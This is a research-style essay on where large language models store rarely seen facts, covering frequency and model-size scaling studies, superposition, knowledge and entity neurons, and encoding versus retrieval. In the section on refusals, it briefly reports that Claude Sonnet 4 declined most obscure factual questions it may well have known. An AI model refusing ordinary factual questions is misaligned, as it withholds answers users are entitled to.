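# Where large language models store rare facts, and whether rare facts need dedicated units

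## What is a rare fact, and what would it mean for one to have its own unit?

A large language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection of documents. It learns facts in the process. Given the words "Dante was born in", a trained model will usually continue with "Florence", using only its weights (also called parameters), the numbers that training adjusts. Models are good at recalling facts that many training documents repeat, but poor at recalling rare facts, which appear in only a few. Larger models recall more of the rare facts.

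Take an invented counterpart to Dante, Ilse Varnholt, a minor potter born in Husum, whose birthplace appears on three web pages. Suppose a model correctly completes a sentence about each person's birthplace. The two facts have the same form, and the same weights are available to store them. The weights might store Varnholt's birthplace in the same way as Dante's, but more weakly. They might store it mixed in with thousands of other facts, where later training easily damages it. Or some small part of the network, perhaps a single neuron, might do nothing except link Varnholt to Husum. To choose between these possibilities, we first have to define "rare" and what it would mean for a fact to have its own unit.

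### What makes a fact rare

Researchers usually write a fact as a triple of subject (Dante), relation (place of birth) and object (Florence). Thousands of different sentences can express the same triple, which makes it hard to count how often a fact appears in training text. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023) instead counted the documents in which the subject and object both appear. They first ran a program called an entity linker on 2.1 terabytes of training text. It tagged mentions of people, places and things with standard identifiers, so that "Dante" and "Alighieri" received the same identifier. For the question of where Dante was born, they then counted the documents tagged with both Dante and Florence.

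The number of documents that mention both a fact's subject and its object is a rough proxy for the number that contain the fact. Kandpal and colleagues took 300 questions and read one of the counted documents for each. They found that 33% of the documents contained enough to answer the question and another 27% contained something relevant, so a count of thirty may mean that about ten documents contain the fact. Counting documents that mention both is still better than counting those that mention either one alone. For facts whose subject and object appeared together in fewer than five documents, the number of documents mentioning the subject alone, or the object alone, no longer tracked whether models answered correctly.

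A rare fact is one that few training documents state, and each occurrence of it is an exposure. "Rare" describes the training data, so a person's birth in Husum can be a rare fact even though being born there is ordinary. There is no agreed cut-off. In one analysis, Kandpal and colleagues classed facts with fewer than 100 relevant documents as rare, and they found that many questions in TriviaQA, a popular quiz dataset, concern facts with between 100 and 100,000. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) says that the field has no single definition, and it applies the term to minority languages and specialist skills as well as facts.

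Most facts are rare because text mentions some facts far more often than others. Drawing on earlier work, Badhe and colleagues describe the frequencies in web text as roughly Zipfian, a power law under which the item at rank *r* occurs about 1/*r* times as often as the most common item. A common explanation is that people write about what others have already written about. Suppose the most common fact appears in a million documents. Then the fact at rank 1,000 appears in a thousand, the one at rank 100,000 in ten, and the one at rank one million in one. Of those million facts, 900,000 appear in fewer than ten documents each. Different web crawls rank facts similarly. Across five training collections, Kandpal and colleagues found rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.97 between the counts for the same quiz questions.

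A rare fact is easy to confuse with a rare entity, a rare token or a memorised passage. If only three pages mention Varnholt, every fact about her is rare, but some facts about famous people are rare too. The name of a notary who drew up a contract for Dante, for example, may survive in only a handful of documents. Models process text as tokens, which are common words or fragments of less common ones, and Badhe and colleagues explain that the programs that split text into tokens break rare names into several pieces. "Varnholt" might become "Var", "n" and "holt", each of which is frequent, so a fact can be rare without containing a rare token. A model may also reproduce a passage word for word, such as a software licence, because the training data repeated that exact string. Recalling a fact is different because the question can be worded in ways that the training data never contained.

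### From a prompt to an answer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe the design in terms of a running vector at each token position, which researchers call the residual stream. It begins as a list of numbers looked up for that token. Each layer of the network then adds two things to it:

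new vector = old vector + attention output + MLP output

Attention carries information between positions. In "Dante was born in", the model predicts the next token from the vector at "in". That vector initially holds nothing about Dante, but attention can bring information to it from the position of his name. The multi-layer perceptron (MLP), also called the feed-forward layer, works on each position separately. After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the final position into a probability for each possible next token.

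An MLP layer consists of many neurons, and a neuron here is a pair of vectors. Call them *k* and *v*, and call the residual stream *x*. The layer multiplies *x* and *k* together entry by entry and sums the result, which gives a large number when the two point the same way. It then applies a simple nonlinear function *g*, often one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The outcome is the neuron's activation, *n* = *g*(*x*·*k*), and the layer's output is the sum over all its neurons:

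MLP output = *n*₁*v*₁ + *n*₂*v*₂ + *n*₃*v*₃ + …

So *k* detects a pattern, and *v* is what the neuron adds when it finds one. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020) proposed reading the layer as a memory, with *k* as the key and *v* as the stored contents. In the 16-layer model they studied, one neuron responded to phrases ending in a time range and another to text about television shows. A Varnholt neuron, if there were one, would have a *k* that matches the residual stream when the text mentions Varnholt and a *v* that makes "Husum" more probable. MLP layers are the natural place to look, if only because they hold about two-thirds of a typical transformer's parameters.

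Training sets all these vectors by gradient updates. After each prediction, it changes each weight slightly in the direction that would have made the correct next token more probable. Badhe and colleagues write that a fact's average effect on the weights is proportional to its frequency. Florence gets many updates while Husum gets three, and every later document keeps adjusting the same weights.

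### Directions that overlap

A network may represent a concept as a direction in the space of activations rather than as a single neuron. Moving further along that direction represents more of the concept, and the direction may involve many neurons at once. The best-known evidence comes from word vectors, where taking the vector for "king", subtracting "man" and adding "woman" lands near "queen". Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) point out in *Toy Models of Superposition* that the residual stream has no natural axes, since one could rotate every vector in it, undo the rotation in the weights that follow, and have the same model. It therefore makes sense to look for a Varnholt direction there, but not a Varnholt neuron. Inside an MLP, the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, which makes the neurons' axes special and concepts somewhat more likely to line up with them.

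Concepts stored along directions at right angles do not interfere with one another, but a space has only as many such directions as it has dimensions. Superposition means storing more concepts than there are dimensions by letting their directions overlap. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through a simple example, in which three concepts share a plane as arrows of equal length pointing out from the centre, 120 degrees apart. Reading a concept back means measuring how far the combined vector extends along that concept's arrow, then replacing any negative value with zero.

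| Concepts active, each at strength 1 | Measured along A, B, C | After removing negatives |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, −½, −½ | 1, 0, 0 |
| A and B | ½, ½, −1 | ½, ½, 0 |
| A, B and C | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When only one concept is active, it is recovered perfectly. When two are active, each is recovered at half strength, and when all three are active, their arrows cancel and none is recovered. This error is called interference. Overlapping storage therefore causes little interference between concepts that seldom occur together, so it should suit facts about obscure people.

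Elhage and colleagues trained small networks on artificial data. With five concepts, two dimensions and every concept usually active, the network represented the two most important concepts, each in its own dimension, and dropped the other three. When each concept was absent 90% of the time, the network represented all five in the same two dimensions, arranged as a pentagon. The data contained no facts, common or rare, so these results illustrate the options but don't show which one a language model uses.

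### What would count as a unit of its own

The word "unit" has at least three senses in this literature: a neuron, a direction that may be spread over many neurons, or a block of parameters, such as a module that designers add on purpose or a component that an analyst obtains by splitting up the trained weights. A fact could have its own unit in one sense but not in the others. Shi and colleagues give an example with two concepts and two neurons, where each concept starts with its own neuron. If both concepts' directions are rotated by 45 degrees, each neuron responds to both concepts, but each concept still has its own direction. The two directions remain at right angles, so the concepts don't interfere with each other.

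"Dedicated" needs pinning down as well, and four tests help.

- *Selectivity*: the unit responds to this item and not to others.
- *Necessity*: recall of the item fails when someone removes or alters the unit's activity, a procedure called ablation.
- *Sufficiency*: activating the unit produces the recall, even where the prompt does not mention the item.
- *Exclusivity*: the unit does no other work.

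Selectivity alone is weak evidence that a fact has its own unit, because a unit can respond to an item without the network using that response. How selective a unit appears also depends on which other items the experimenter tested.

Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, show how far a neuron can get. Working with 200 popular entities, they looked for MLP neurons that respond strongly and steadily to one entity across prompts such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump". For Barack Obama, in an open model called Qwen2.5-7B, the search picked out one neuron in an early layer. Multiplying its activation by −3 cut a score for recall about Obama from 1.0 to 0.123, while the score for Trump stayed at 0.996. (This is harsher than switching the neuron off. It subtracts what the neuron normally adds, three times over, and so may exaggerate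 the dependence.)

To test sufficiency, they replaced the entity's name with "X", set the vector at that position to an average over entities, and activated the neuron matched to that entity. They tried this on 109 questions that the model could answer when the name was present. The model's five most probable tokens included a correct first token in 63.3% of cases, compared with 1.8% when they activated another entity's neuron. They chose the activation strength separately for each entity, which they acknowledge may inflate the result.

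Take the name of Obama's wife as an example of a single fact. Compared with the same question about other people, a neuron of this kind can be selective, necessary and sufficient for that fact. It still fails exclusivity, because it also gives access to other facts about Obama, so it is at most a neuron for Obama, not for his marriage. Even entities are not fully separated. In the published map, Japan shares its top neuron with the Empire of Japan, and Madrid shares one with the football club Atlético de Madrid. This may be partly because the method measures activations at the last token of a name, and the names in each pair end in the same word.

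Exclusivity is the hardest test to pass. It is also the hardest to run, because it requires looking at everything else that activates a neuron. Geva and colleagues did part of this. They sampled 160 neurons, retrieved the 25 pieces of training text that activated each one most, and asked graduate students to identify what the texts had in common. The students found an average of 3.6 patterns per neuron. A typical input also activated between 10% and 50% of the 4,096 neurons in a layer. The texts came from ordinary Wikipedia articles and weren't sorted by rarity, so a sample of 160 neurons could easily have missed a few reserved for rare facts.

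### The rival answers

One answer is that each fact is stored in a small set of neurons. *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (Niu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes how Damai Dai and colleagues traced individual subject-relation-object triples to between two and five MLP neurons. Suppressing those neurons made the correct object less probable while largely sparing other tokens. The usual example, that Ottawa is the capital of Canada, is not a rare fact. But the idea is especially appealing for rare facts, because an association that training reinforces only three times seems more likely to survive if later updates leave its weights alone. Niu and colleagues doubt the evidence. When they applied the same procedure to grammar, they found one neuron common to "this" and "that" and another common to "these" and "those". Their version of the search also adjusts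 its threshold until two to five neurons remain, so the small number comes partly from the search itself.

The opposing view is that all facts, common and rare, share storage. A unit reserved for Varnholt would sit idle through almost all of training and use. Superposition can avoid that waste, but it causes interference. Badhe and colleagues cite theoretical work in which this interference mostly harms low-frequency items, which would make the memory of Varnholt's birthplace fragile even though it has no special location.

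Shared storage with some specialisation lies between these. Yona and colleagues favour a version in which a single early neuron identifies the entity and gives access to facts distributed across the rest of the network. Dante might then have his own neuron, while the fact of his birthplace has none. All 200 entities in their study were popular, so it doesn't show whether a rare entity like Varnholt would have one too.

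## How does recall depend on a fact's frequency and the model's size?

Kandpal and colleagues measured how recall depends on a fact's frequency and on model size, using open models whose training data they could search. The BLOOM models ranged from 560 million to 176 billion parameters. They showed each model four sample questions with answers, asked a new question, and marked the reply correct only if it exactly matched an accepted answer. On TriviaQA, the largest BLOOM model answered about 25% of questions correctly when around ten training documents mentioned both the fact's subject and object, and more than 55% when ten thousand did. On facts with over 100,000 such documents, it was more than four times as accurate as the smallest BLOOM model.

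Kandpal and colleagues tested whether models do worse on rare facts simply because questions about them are harder. They trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model on a web dataset called C4. They then deleted every document relevant to a sample of TriviaQA questions, which removed about 30% of the dataset, and trained a new model on the rest. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that had originally had many relevant documents, so those documents had been causing the correct answers. It barely changed on questions that had had few, because the first model had already got most of them wrong. The experiment is good evidence that exposures matter for common facts, but it can't show how much a third or fourth exposure adds for a rare one.

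For facts with fewer than 100 relevant documents, they also plotted BLOOM's accuracy against the logarithm of model size and got almost a straight line (R² = 0.98, where 1 is a perfect fit). Each tenfold increase in parameters bought the same number of percentage points. Extending the line to human accuracy gave a model of more than 10¹⁸ parameters, millions of times larger than any they had tested. (Their introduction gives 10¹⁵ as an example instead.)

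Alex Mallen and colleagues studied the same problem at about the same time with PopQA, a set of questions about entities of varying popularity. Kandpal and colleagues explain that Mallen's group used Wikipedia popularity as a proxy for frequency instead of counting training documents. Mallen's group also found that accuracy rises with frequency. The proxy is easy to compute and works for models whose training data is secret. But it gives every fact about an entity the same score, so Dante's birthplace and the name of his notary would count as equally common.

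### One formula for frequency and size

Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, combined frequency and size in a single formula. They asked 38 models to list ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics. To estimate how often a topic appears in training data, they used the number of works about it in OpenAlex, an open catalogue of research. The numbers ran from over 8 million for "energy" down to 32 for "school dropout prevention in rural areas". A program called SourceVerify then searched for the 8,913 references that the models produced and compared their titles, authors, years, venues and identifiers with real records. Each model received a score between 0 and 1 on each topic, based on how accurate and how relevant its references were. (Smith co-founded SourceVerify. The other four authors checked it by hand and found that it never accepted an invented reference,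 though it rejected some real ones that contained mistakes.)

They fitted the formula to 16 models with between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters:

quality = σ(1.48 log₁₀ *P* + 0.46 log₁₀ *S* − 5.19)

Here *P* is the number of parameters in billions, and *S* is the number of works on the topic. The function σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. It is nearly flat at both ends and steepest at *z* = 0.

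Take a 70-billion-parameter model and the topic of climate change, on which OpenAlex lists about 1.2 million works. The first two terms come to 2.73 and 2.80, so *z* = 2.73 + 2.80 − 5.19 = 0.34, and the predicted quality is 0.58. For school dropout prevention in rural areas, the second term is only 0.69. That makes *z* = −1.77 and the predicted quality 0.15. The same calculation for two other sizes gives:

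| Parameters | Climate change (1.2 million works) | Rural school dropout prevention (32 works) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 0.26 | 0.04 |
| 70 billion | 0.58 | 0.15 |
| 405 billion | 0.81 | 0.35 |

Making the model ten times larger adds 1.48 to *z*, while making the literature ten times larger adds only 0.46. A model should therefore do as well on a topic as a model a tenth of its size does on one with about 1,600 times as many works. A score of 0.90 on rural school dropout prevention would still take about 33 trillion parameters according to the published coefficients, or about 50 trillion according to Smith and colleagues. Both figures are tens of thousands of times smaller than the 10¹⁸ estimated by Kandpal and colleagues. The two tests are different, but a gap that wide is a good reason not to treat the estimates from either test as forecasts.

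The formula accounts for 60% of the variation in scores across the 16 models. Size alone accounts for 42%, and topic frequency adds another 18 points. Within a single model family, the formula accounts for 74% to 94%, though each family had only three to six models. Training also matters, since the 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 scored 0.32 and 0.05. The fit excluded DeepSeek V4 Pro, the largest model in the study at 1.6 trillion parameters. The formula predicts a score of 0.91 for it on climate change, where it scored 0.90, and 0.56 on rural school dropout prevention, where it scored 0.43.

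These results concern rare topics rather than rare facts. A model can list any papers on a topic, so it may name the ones that its training data mentioned most. A topic with 32 works also has far fewer possible correct answers than one with a million. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that *S* does not separate how often a topic's facts appear from how many facts the topic contains. Another of their analyses comes closer to single facts. They looked up how many times other papers had cited each reference that a model recalled correctly. The median was 2,419 citations for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and 806 for the 405-billion-parameter version. Heavily cited papers appear in more reference lists, so larger models seem to recall individual facts with fewer exposures.

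Recall also declines gradually as models get smaller. SourceVerify fully confirmed 72% of the references from the 405-billion-parameter Llama and 30% of those from the 8-billion-parameter one. Many of the rest were real papers with a wrong year, venue or co-author. The smallest Llama, with 1 billion parameters, mostly filled in a template. For example, eight of its nine references on political science were Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy* with a different year each time. The gradual decline seems consistent with overlapping storage, but it could also occur if a model stored each of the several facts in a reference separately and lost them one at a time.

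Smith and colleagues based the shape of their formula on superposition. Suppose each fact has its own direction, and these directions are roughly random in a space of *N* dimensions. Two of them typically overlap by about 1/√*N*, which creates background interference. The model recalls a fact if its signal, which grows with the fact's frequency, is stronger than this interference. More parameters mean more dimensions and less interference, so a larger model can recall rarer facts.

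However, dedicated units would produce much the same curve. If every fact needed its own neuron, a larger model would have more neurons available, and training would presumably assign them to the most common facts first. Smith and colleagues use superposition to motivate their formula, but they didn't derive the formula from it or examine any model's internals.

### Questions that only large models answer

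Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, asked models for facts such as a museum's founding year, or a little-known computer scientist's field and one topic they had worked on. Li sorted 1,400 questions into seven tiers of obscurity using six "landmark" models, which ranged from one with 0.5 billion parameters to Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each question went into the tier of the smallest landmark that answered it correctly, or into tier 7 if none did. If a larger landmark missed a question that a smaller one had answered correctly, Li discarded it as probably ambiguous, which removed about 15% of the questions.

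The test therefore counts a question as obscure if only large models can answer it, which is not quite the same as the question being about a rare fact. Li drew the harder questions from Wikipedia subjects with fewer page views and from researchers with fewer citations, but didn't count training documents. The sorting also builds some of the size effect into the test, because a question reaches a higher tier only if a larger model answers it correctly after a smaller one has failed. Li found almost the same fit when leaving out each model in turn, but this doesn't fully solve the problem because the test still included the questions selected using the landmark models.

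Across 93 open models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, accuracy rose by about 16 percentage points for every tenfold increase in size (R² = 0.91). This linear trend combines seven S-shaped curves, one for each tier of difficulty. Accuracy rises little with size on the easiest and hardest tiers, because most models already answer the easiest questions correctly and hardly any can answer the hardest. It rises most on tier 4, by about 30 points for every tenfold increase. Recall of a rare fact may therefore seem unaffected by size across a wide range of small models, then improve over a fairly narrow range of larger ones.

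Newer models of the same size were barely more accurate, gaining about 0.13 points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. On GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, the gain was about 2 points a month. Better training has evidently made models of a given size better at reasoning without helping them recall many more obscure facts. Li takes this as evidence that facts use up a roughly fixed number of bits per parameter.

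Li also studied mixture-of-experts models, which contain many MLP blocks, called experts, and use only a few of them for each token. The total number of parameters predicted accuracy better than the number used for each token (R² of 0.67 against 0.41). Smith and colleagues also found that these models fit the general trend when plotted by total size. Parameters that aren't used for most tokens must therefore contribute to factual recall. This makes it less implausible that a unit could be active only when Varnholt's name comes up, but it doesn't show that any expert specialises in rare facts, let alone in a single one.

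Li's data also suggest that an entity's fame is a poor guide to how well models recall a particular fact about it. For entities with articles in at least 16 language editions of Wikipedia, models gave the right name 73% of the time and the right year 47% of the time. For entities with five editions or fewer, the figures were 30% and 26%. Texts about a famous bridge repeat its name often but seldom mention when it opened. Models also recalled the founding years of journals better than the entities' fame would predict, and those of towns worse. Li concludes that each fact needs enough mentions of its own. This would be expected if models store facts about an entity at least partly separately, since a single record from which every fact was equally easy to read would not produce the gap between names and years.

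Among the best models by mid-2026, GPT-5.5 scored 83% overall and 67% on tier 6, and Claude Fable 5 scored 81% overall. The best models' scores on tier 7 ranged from 22% to 28%, though Li thinks that some of those answers were lucky guesses and that a few of the questions were too easy for the tier.

Li also used the line in reverse to estimate the sizes of models whose developers don't disclose them, but these estimates are much less reliable than the trend. The first version of the paper, from April 2026, estimated that GPT-5.5 had 9.7 trillion parameters. Sturb and LawrenceC (2026), in *sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, then checked Li's code and questions. The scoring deducted marks for wrong answers, but the code reset any negative tier score to zero, although the paper said it did not. This raised the scores of small models, which guess a lot. Sturb and LawrenceC also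 flagged 131 of the 1,400 questions as ambiguous or wrong, often because two researchers shared a name. Correcting both problems cut the estimates for the largest models from about 10 trillion parameters to about 1.5 trillion.

Li responded that the first version had taken about four days to produce with AI coding agents. Li also listed estimates for GPT-5.5 that ranged from 1.9 to 10.4 trillion parameters, depending on the scoring and on which open models were used in the fit, and wrote that the method "cannot reliably estimate the parameter counts of closed-source models". The revised paper does not penalize wrong answers and puts GPT-5.5 between 1.5 and 15 trillion. However, Sturb and LawrenceC found that the lack of improvement over time held up in every check they tried.

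Refusals cause a further problem, because a score based on correct answers doesn't separate facts the model knows but declines to state from facts it never learned. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 73% on Li's questions, but its successor, Claude Sonnet 4, scored only 51%. In tier 5, Sonnet 4 declined to answer 85% of the questions, compared with 15% for the older model. Sonnet 4's weights may well contain many of the facts it declined to state.

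### Missing from the weights, or only hard to retrieve?

If a model fails to say that Ilse Varnholt was born in Husum, its weights may not contain the fact, in which case there is no unit to look for. Or the weights may contain the fact, but the question fails to elicit it. There might then be a unit for it, which a researcher who studied only facts the model recalls correctly would never find.

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tried to separate the two cases. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and gave 13 models the roughly 100-word passage leading up to each fact, cut off just before the answer. In one test the model continued the passage, and in another it answered a question placed at the end. They called a fact "encoded" if more than half of the model's answers were correct in either test. They called it "known" only if the model also passed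 that threshold on four separate questions without the passage. Two of these questions asked for the object of the fact, and two asked for the subject.

By this measure, the strongest models, including GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro, had encoded 95% to 98% of the facts, but without step-by-step reasoning they could not reliably recall about a quarter to a third of them. Smaller models had encoded far fewer. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of facts not encoded fell from 85% at 1 billion parameters to 23% at 27 billion.

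Calderon and colleagues also compared facts from the least-viewed fifth of their Wikipedia pages with facts from the most-viewed fifth. Their percentages for Gemini-3-Pro, multiplied out, give this breakdown:

| Outcome | Least-viewed pages | Most-viewed pages |
|---|---|---|
| Not encoded | 5.5% | 0.5% |
| Encoded, and known without reasoning | 59.8% | 84.2% |
| Encoded, and known only with reasoning | 19.0% | 11.2% |
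| Encoded, but not known even with reasoning | 15.7% | 4.1% |

Most failures on less-viewed pages are therefore retrieval failures. Letting the model reason before it answers recovers about half of them, even though the questions don't require a chain of deductions. Calderon and colleagues think reasoning mainly helps the model retrieve facts it has already encoded. In the models built for reasoning, it recovered 40% to 65% of the encoded facts they couldn't recall directly, but at most 20% of the facts they hadn't encoded.

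A fact counts as encoded if the model passes one of two tests, but as known only if it passes all four. This inflates the overall gap between encoding and knowing, but can't by itself explain why the gap is wider for less-viewed pages, because the same rules apply to both groups. Calderon and colleagues stress that the groups differ by only 5 points in encoding but by 21 in recall. However, nearly all facts in the popular group are encoded, which leaves little room for a difference in points. Facts from less-viewed pages were 11 times as likely as those from popular pages not to be encoded and, if encoded, about 2.4 times as likely not to be known.

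A hundred words of context may also help a model guess. Calderon and colleagues tried to exclude guessable facts, but a passage about potters in North Frisia would make Husum a more likely guess for Varnholt's birthplace even for a model that had never encountered Varnholt. And a Wikipedia page with few readers may still have many copies in the training data. Li's results suggest that the facts behind the hardest questions may be missing altogether, because reasoning helped most in the middle tiers but made no difference in tier 7. Retrieval may be the main problem for obscure facts on Wikipedia, while facts with only three exposures, like Varnholt's birthplace, may mostly be absent.

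Calderon and colleagues relied on what models wrote, whereas Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, examined internal activity in three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They used about 1,700 questions about spouses, authors, record labels and manufacturers. For each question, they had the model generate 1,000 answers, added the correct one if it was missing, and compared ways of ranking the answers. Some methods used only the probabilities the model assigned to its output. Another used a simple classifier, trained on other questions to predict from the model's internal activations whether an answer was correct.

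Each method was scored on how often it ranked a correct answer above an incorrect one. The classifier did better in all three models, by 40% on average, with a range from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. In 9% of questions, the classifier ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced that answer in 1,000 attempts.

So a model's activations can carry information about a fact that the model practically never states. But the classifier was given the correct answer. Its success shows that something inside the model responds differently to "Husum" than to other towns when the question is about Varnholt, but not that the model could produce "Husum" unaided. Gekhman and colleagues didn't sort their questions by frequency either, so the size of this effect for rare facts is unknown.

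Both studies complicate the search for where a fact is stored. When ablating a neuron stops a model from answering a question, the neuron might have stored the fact, or it might have been part of the route by which that particular question reached it. If a model can store a fact without being able to retrieve it, losing the answer isn't enough to show that the fact is gone. Researchers would at least have to check whether the model still completes the original passage, or whether its activations still favour the correct answer.

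### When one name is much more common than the other

Common facts can also interfere with the recall of rare ones, which Yuji Zhang and colleagues (2025) call knowledge overshadowing. Smith and colleagues describe this finding as common knowledge suppressing the retrieval of related but less common facts, and Li adds that errors increase with the logarithm of the common knowledge's popularity. For instance, a model asked where Varnholt was born might give the birthplace of a more famous German potter. On this account, whether the model recalls a rare fact depends on competing facts as well as on how often it saw the rare fact in training. That fits shared storage, but a dedicated Varnholt neuron could also be overridden if the question activated stronger neurons that favoured another town.

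Recall also depends on which of a fact's two names comes first. *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?* (He, He and colleagues, 2025) studied relations that hold in both directions, such as being siblings, spouses or neighbouring territories. The study counted how often each name appeared in the training data of OLMo, a family of fully open models, then tested models on pairs in which one name appeared at least 100,000 times and the other much less often, in some cases under 1,000 times. Models generally recognised a fact more often when the more common name came first. For example, one model correctly said yes when asked whether the footballer Diego Maradona has a sibling named Raul Maradona, but failed when asked whether Raul has a sibling named Diego. When both names were common, the order made no significant difference.

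Because the questions were yes-or-no, the model never had to produce the rare name, so difficulty generating it can't explain the difference. But the correct answer was always yes, so the results would look the same if a famous name at the start of a question makes a model more inclined to agree. Calderon and colleagues found that most models did worse on reverse questions than forward ones when answering in their own words, but at least as well when choosing from a list. They defined direction by the order of the names in the source text and didn't separate common names from rare ones, so the two findings are compatible.

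The asymmetry suggests that a model doesn't keep a single record of the brothers' relationship that both names activate equally well. A neuron of the kind described earlier, with a *k* that matches Diego and a *v* that makes "Raul" more probable, doesn't help with a question that starts from Raul. The model would need a second association for that, and training might never have made it strong because Raul is mentioned so rarely. Alternatively, there may be one shared record that Raul's name activates only weakly. The study by He and colleagues measured only the models' answers, but ablation could help tell these explanations apart, since damaging a shared record should harm recall in both directions, whereas separate associations could fail one at a time.

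## Where in the network are facts found, and do the methods show storage?

To find out which parts of a network a fact depends on, researchers interfere with the network while it recalls the fact and measure how the answer changes. They call this localisation. The example used below is the prompt "Dante Alighieri was born in", with "Florence" as the right answer. The probabilities given for this prompt are invented, but the averages are real results. Methods differ in whether they examine single neurons or whole layers, and in whether they look at the position of the name or the position where the model gives its answer. Each can show that recall depends on a component, but showing that the component stores the fact is much harder.

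### Neurons as entries in a memory

Geva and colleagues tested both parts of their key-value interpretation, the *k* that detects a pattern and the *v* that the neuron then adds, on their 16-layer model. They used ordinary text patterns instead of facts. Neurons in layers 1 to 9 mostly responded to surface features, such as a particular last word, while those in layers 10 to 16 responded more to meaning.

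To read a neuron's *v*, they multiplied it by the matrix that turns the model's final vector into next-token probabilities, which gives a ranking of tokens. They then checked whether the top token was the one that came next in the training text that activated the neuron most. It almost never was in the first ten layers. In the upper layers, the match rate rose to 3.5%, which is thousands of times higher than chance but still a small minority of neurons.

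A layer's output also rarely comes from one neuron. In at least 68% of the examples, the layer's top-ranked token was not the top-ranked token of any of its neurons. So a layer could rank "Florence" first because hundreds of neurons each raise its score a little, even if none of them ranks it first. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) still presents the key-value description as one interpretation, but that description fits any MLP layer, whether each fact uses one neuron or thousands.

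### Knowledge neurons

In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) studied facts rather than text patterns. They used BERT, an early transformer that fills in blanks. It has 12 layers, each with 3,072 MLP neurons. Our prompt would become "Dante Alighieri was born in ___", and they would examine the neurons at the blank.

Let *P*(*a*) be the probability of "Florence" when a neuron's activation is *a*, and let *n* be the neuron's normal activation on this prompt. The neuron's score is

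score = *n* ∫₀¹ *P*′(*αn*) *dα*

This method is called integrated gradients. In practice, Dai and colleagues raised the activation from zero to its normal value in 20 steps, measured the slope of the probability at each step, and added up the results. For a single neuron, the integral equals *P*(*n*) − *P*(0), so if "Florence" has a probability of 0.60 normally and 0.48 with the neuron at zero, the neuron's score is 0.12.

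They kept the neurons that scored at least a fifth as high as the best one. They repeated this with other wordings of the same fact and kept only the neurons that turned up for most wordings. This was meant to remove neurons that respond to grammar or to particular words.

Across 27,738 facts, the search found an average of 4.13 neurons per fact, mostly in the top layers. Two facts with the same relation, such as two people's birthplaces, shared 1.23 neurons on average, compared with 0.09 for facts with different relations. Roughly 30% of Dante's knowledge neurons would therefore also be found for another person's birthplace. Dai and colleagues set to zero the output vectors of the 20 neurons that appeared most often across birthplace facts. The model's perplexity on birthplace prompts, a measure of how badly it predicts the answers, rose from 1,450 to 2,996, while its perplexity on other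 relations rose by only 1.1%.

Setting a fact's own knowledge neurons to zero lowered the probability of the correct answer by 29% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31%. If the correct answer "Florence" had a probability of 0.60, a 29% reduction would lower it to about 0.43, so most of the probability would remain. The test is also partly circular, because the search selects neurons for which lower activations make the answer less probable, and setting them to zero tests for the same effect.

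In a separate test, Dai and colleagues collected sentences from the web that mentioned both the subject and the object of a fact, blanked out the object, and measured how active the fact's neurons were. The average was 0.485, compared with 0.019 for sentences collected using the subject alone. However, they chose the blanked word in the second group at random, so for a birthplace, the blank always stood for a place in the first group but could stand for anything in the second. A neuron that responds whenever the name of a city would fit could therefore produce this difference without storing anything about Dante.

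One of Dai and colleagues' examples is better controlled. Cao Yunding, a footballer born in Shanghai, played for Shanghai Shenhua. Three neurons the search had linked to his birthplace were most active for sentences that said he was born in Shanghai, and least active for sentences that named him alongside his club. The person and the missing word are the same in both, so these neurons must respond to something about the relation. They might still respond to any sentence about a birthplace. Cao is much less famous than Dante, but they didn't count how often his birthplace appeared in BERT's training data.

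Niu and colleagues, who had found similar neurons for "this" and "these", also found that the same kind of edit works on grammar. A successful edit therefore doesn't show that the edited neurons hold facts rather than more general patterns about which words fit where. Dai and colleagues had tried to exclude neurons for such patterns by varying the wording, but this can't exclude neurons for a pattern that every wording shares. For example, every way of asking for Dante's birthplace calls for the name of a place.

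### More than one set of neurons for the same fact

Ablation can also miss neurons that store a fact, because other neurons may supply the same answer. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Cracking Factual Knowledge*, studied this in GPT-2 and the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. They grouped together a fact's knowledge neurons that were connected by strong weights. They kept the groups that could each support the correct answer on their own, then suppressed them one after another.

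Suppressing some of the groups of neurons lowered the answer's probability by less than 20%, as long as one group remained active. Suppressing the last group as well brought the total fall to about 40% to 60%. These groups are called degenerate knowledge neurons, after biologists' term for different structures that can do the same job. Each group can also take part in storing other facts, so it is more than a spare copy.

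This makes a failed ablation hard to interpret. If switching off a set of neurons leaves "Florence" almost as probable as before, the set may still hold the fact, with another set as a backup. The groups also fail the exclusivity test, since they serve several facts. But Chen and colleagues selected groups that worked alone, and they didn't sort their facts by training frequency. A fact seen thousands of times in training seems more likely to have a backup than one seen three times, so a rare fact could be easier to disable even if the model stores it in the same way.

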